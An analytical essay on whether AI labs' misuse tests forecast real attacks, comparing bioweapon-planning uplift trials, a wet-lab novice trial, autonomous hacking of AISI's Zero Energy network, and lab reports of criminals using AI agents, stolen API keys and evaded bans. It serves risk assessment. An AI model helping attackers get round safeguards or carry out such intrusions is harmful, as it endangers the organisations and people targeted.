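AI labs learn about misuse mainly from tests, not from their staff's everyday work. Testers often use a model without its safeguards, have plenty of computing power, and can ask the people who trained the model for help. An attacker usually has to get around the safeguards, avoid a ban, and keep the plan secret, which limits whom they can ask for help. Someone planning a biological attack may also have no laboratory and little experience working in one.

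These differences suggest that attackers will achieve less than testers with the same model, but attackers also have some advantages. A criminal can look at thousands of networks and pick the weakest, while a tester has to break into a particular one. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. Some real systems are evidently easier to enter than a well-built test.

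Criminals can also get around a small budget by stealing access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys from the company's customers and ran attacks at those customers' expense. One political activist kept a campaign going for a month this way. A Russian-speaking criminal thought a lab's early access was worth stealing, and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed.

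### Written plans for biological harm

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude helped people plan a biological attack. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, summarises the design in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute lists no such trial for the other six companies, which include OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

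Anthropic reported that plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the control group's 25%. The groups were so small that one unusually good or bad plan could move an average by several points.

In separate tests, experts saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, according to The Stack, but Anthropic found that its models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". That is many actors, not all, so a few might notice the errors and correct them. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons, so it released the model with extra protections as a precaution.

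### What happened in the laboratory

About a month after that release, the research organisation Active Site began a randomised trial of practical laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters.

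The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks. Biology experts and people with strong forecasting records made predictions about the results before they were known.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: all three core tasks | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Result: growing cells (one core task) | 55.3% | 68.8% |

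The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but four people succeeded with it and five without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The difference in success at growing cells could also be due to chance, though it was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped novices a little, and a very large effect is unlikely.

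People who used AI more weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. So among people who misuse AI, the heaviest users may not be the most dangerous. Both the group with AI and the group without it rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, developers still believed that AI had sped them up even though it had slowed them down.

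### Why better plans may add few attackers

The two biology studies measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. But together they suggest that a lab that sees a large gain on paper might greatly overestimate how many more people could cause harm.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people can write a sound plan and 20 have the practical skill to carry one out. Of those 20, 18 can already plan, because people tend to learn both in the same laboratories. A new model then makes planning ability six times as common, raising the number of competent planners from 100 to 600, including all 20 people with practical skill. The number who can do both rises only from 18 to 20. A model that did nothing for planning but made the practical skill 1.4 times as common could raise that number from 18 to about 25.

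A trial that grades plans can show that a model removes one obstacle to misuse, but not whether that obstacle was what stopped people. This is one reason to ask, as Ho and Berg (2025) do in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, whether the labs' biological tests measure the danger they are meant to.

Trained biologists already have the practical skill, and Hong and colleagues suggest that experts are also better at recognising a wrong answer and asking the right follow-up question. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it can't show how much AI would help a researcher who wanted to do harm. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Anthropic has since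 added a virology uplift trial, aimed at a higher level of risk, to its tests of a later model. A trial of practical work with today's models would be more useful than another trial that grades plans.

### Hacking without human help

The gap between plan and practice is much smaller in hacking, because an agent can carry out the plan itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested this on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that earlier test networks contained a planted way in, while Zero Energy had none and had stronger security. A security firm helped build the network, and the NCSC reviewed its design.

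Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its test networks before. The model succeeded 12 times out of 12, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

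A real attack would have been harder in several ways, which Zorz (2026) lists in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but nobody monitoring it, one of the standard Windows defences was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares them to an attacker who already has a foothold. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

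The absence of defenders probably matters most, and it matters more for slow attacks. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, an attack would go unnoticed 11% of the time if it lasted 42.6 hours, 45% if it lasted 15.4 hours, and 76% if it was as short as the fastest run. The 5% is invented, and a good team might do much better against a noisy agent. But a faster model is harder to catch than a slower one if the hourly chance of detection is the same for both.

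AISI also calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since more computing power, better supporting software or a skilled human could improve it. AISI didn't measure how much the models help a human attacker, but a user in this test would have had almost nothing to do beyond setting the goal. Someone with no hacking skill could have got the same result, provided they had the model without its safeguards. If agents can work like that against real networks, what attackers can do will depend more on their access to the model than on their expertise.

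A model with a perfect record on Zero Energy can still fail against other targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on challenges rated hard was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

OpenAI had partly anticipated this. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. AISI's tests support the rating. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a less restricted version only to approved security professionals.

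### What developers have caught

The labs also publish accounts of real misuse. Anthropic's report of August 2025 covered romance scams, stolen payment cards and fake identities, along with a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. In November the company described a suspected state-sponsored group that had set up Claude to attack roughly 30 targets with little human help. OpenAI and Google were more reserved in 2025, reporting that attackers were mostly using AI to do familiar things faster, not to gain new abilities.

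Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers the period from December 2025 to August 2026. AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it describes, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data. The actors had very different backgrounds:

- Russian-speaking spies, whom Anthropic links to a known state group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.
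- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products.
- Criminals associated with the group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data from about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work.
- A single French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers, and that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people even a year earlier. But one person had already attacked 17 organisations in the 2025 extortion case, so the change looks less sudden. "Unskilled" is also a poor description of some of these people. One of the students had been an intern at a security company, and the activist wrote custom software, though with Claude's help.

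The labs' larger collections of cases may be better evidence about skill than the most striking individual cases. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic found that "orchestration", rather than technical skill, now separated the most dangerous users from the rest. Orchestration means getting many agents to work together on a long task, which is also how Anthropic's own engineers increasingly work. Criminals have thus followed lab staff in how they use AI, as someone studying lead users might have predicted, but without the same training.

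These reports can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic chose the 2026 cases because they were notable, and it sees only what happens on its own service. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer won't appear in the reports, and careful attackers are harder to catch. Anthropic found almost no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Good safeguards may explain this, but Fable had also been on sale for less than three months by the end of August.

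The reports also do not measure uplift in the strict sense, because Anthropic can only estimate what the attackers would have done without AI. ShinyHunters, for example, was already known for large data thefts.

### From a lab's test to a real attack

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI test, an attack on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, AISI reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. One company's decision to hold back a model therefore protected others only until a rival developed a similarly capable one.

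Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in major browsers, in late February. The security company Xint later tested whether seven commercially available models could find one serious flaw in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the flaw was out of reach in May, cost $43 to find in July and cost $4 in September. That suggests ordinary customers got this ability about five months after a lab's staff did. But Xint sells tools for finding such flaws, and its researchers already knew where this one was. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack.

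Real attacks followed more slowly at first. In June, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software companies then issued security updates at record rates, but by late September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. That was still true in early November, when *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported a new warning from the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

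Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The two statements can both be true if some attackers switched to AI without attacking more often, or if the agency needed time to recognise the pattern. The rise began about five months after Anthropic published its findings on Mythos in April.

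The NCSC attributed the rise to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The rise therefore does not show that attackers had a model like Mythos. In AISI's tests during 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking, and AISI found narrower gaps in early 2026. So the attacks of autumn 2026 may owe more to what labs could do in late 2025 than to Mythos.

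A better-documented case is the method that Anthropic described in November 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic had found spies, criminals and lone activists working the same way. The method therefore took at most nine months to spread from a suspected state group to individuals, although Anthropic's own publicity may have helped. Anthropic doesn't say exactly when, in the nine months its report covers, the students searched for unknown flaws, so they may have started before Mythos existed.

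Attackers who are already skilled seem to adopt each method first, with less skilled ones following once somebody has packaged it as software.

### Early warning, upper bound or poor guide

The case for treating a lab's findings as an early warning is strongest in hacking. OpenAI's concern about Astra, AISI's tests and the NCSC's observations are consistent with one another. The warnings came months before attacks rose, which is long enough to install updates and close forgotten accounts. The NCSC says such basic measures would prevent nearly everything it has seen. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC treats the Zero Energy result as a reason for every organisation to reassess its risk, even though no company has yet reported an attack like it.

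An early warning can be useful even if it often turns out to be wrong. If preparing costs $1 million and would prevent an attack that would cost $100 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 1%. A growth forecaster who was wrong that often would be of little use. This reasoning holds only if people keep responding to warnings, which becomes less likely after several false alarms.

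Treating the labs' findings as an upper bound is riskier, because attackers have more time, more targets and, eventually, better models. An attacker with the same model on the same day will usually achieve less than the labs' testers, who have the best models and no safeguards to get around. But a negative result applies only to the model tested, the date and the effort the testers made. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, yet within months AI could do more than that result suggested. A lab's testers may also miss a use that an expert in another field would find.

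Others would say that the labs' findings are a poor guide because motive and practical obstacles determine how much misuse occurs. The biology trial supports this view for novices. Lack of motive also explains why many people who could do great harm never try, and no test of a model measures motive. But motive explains the level of misuse better than it explains changes in that level. If the number of people able to hack hospitals doubles, attacks can rise even if the number who want to stays the same. Neither lack of motive nor practical difficulty seems likely to give lasting protection against hacking, because money is a common motive and an AI agent can do the practical work.

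The labs' findings thus forecast hacking better than biological misuse, and the kind of attack better than the number of attacks. AISI could learn more about the number by giving people with different levels of hacking skill the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, and asking them to attack a network that a security team was actively defending. A comparison group would attempt the same task without AI. If beginners with AI did nearly as well as experts, the number of possible attackers would be much larger than the number of skilled hackers.
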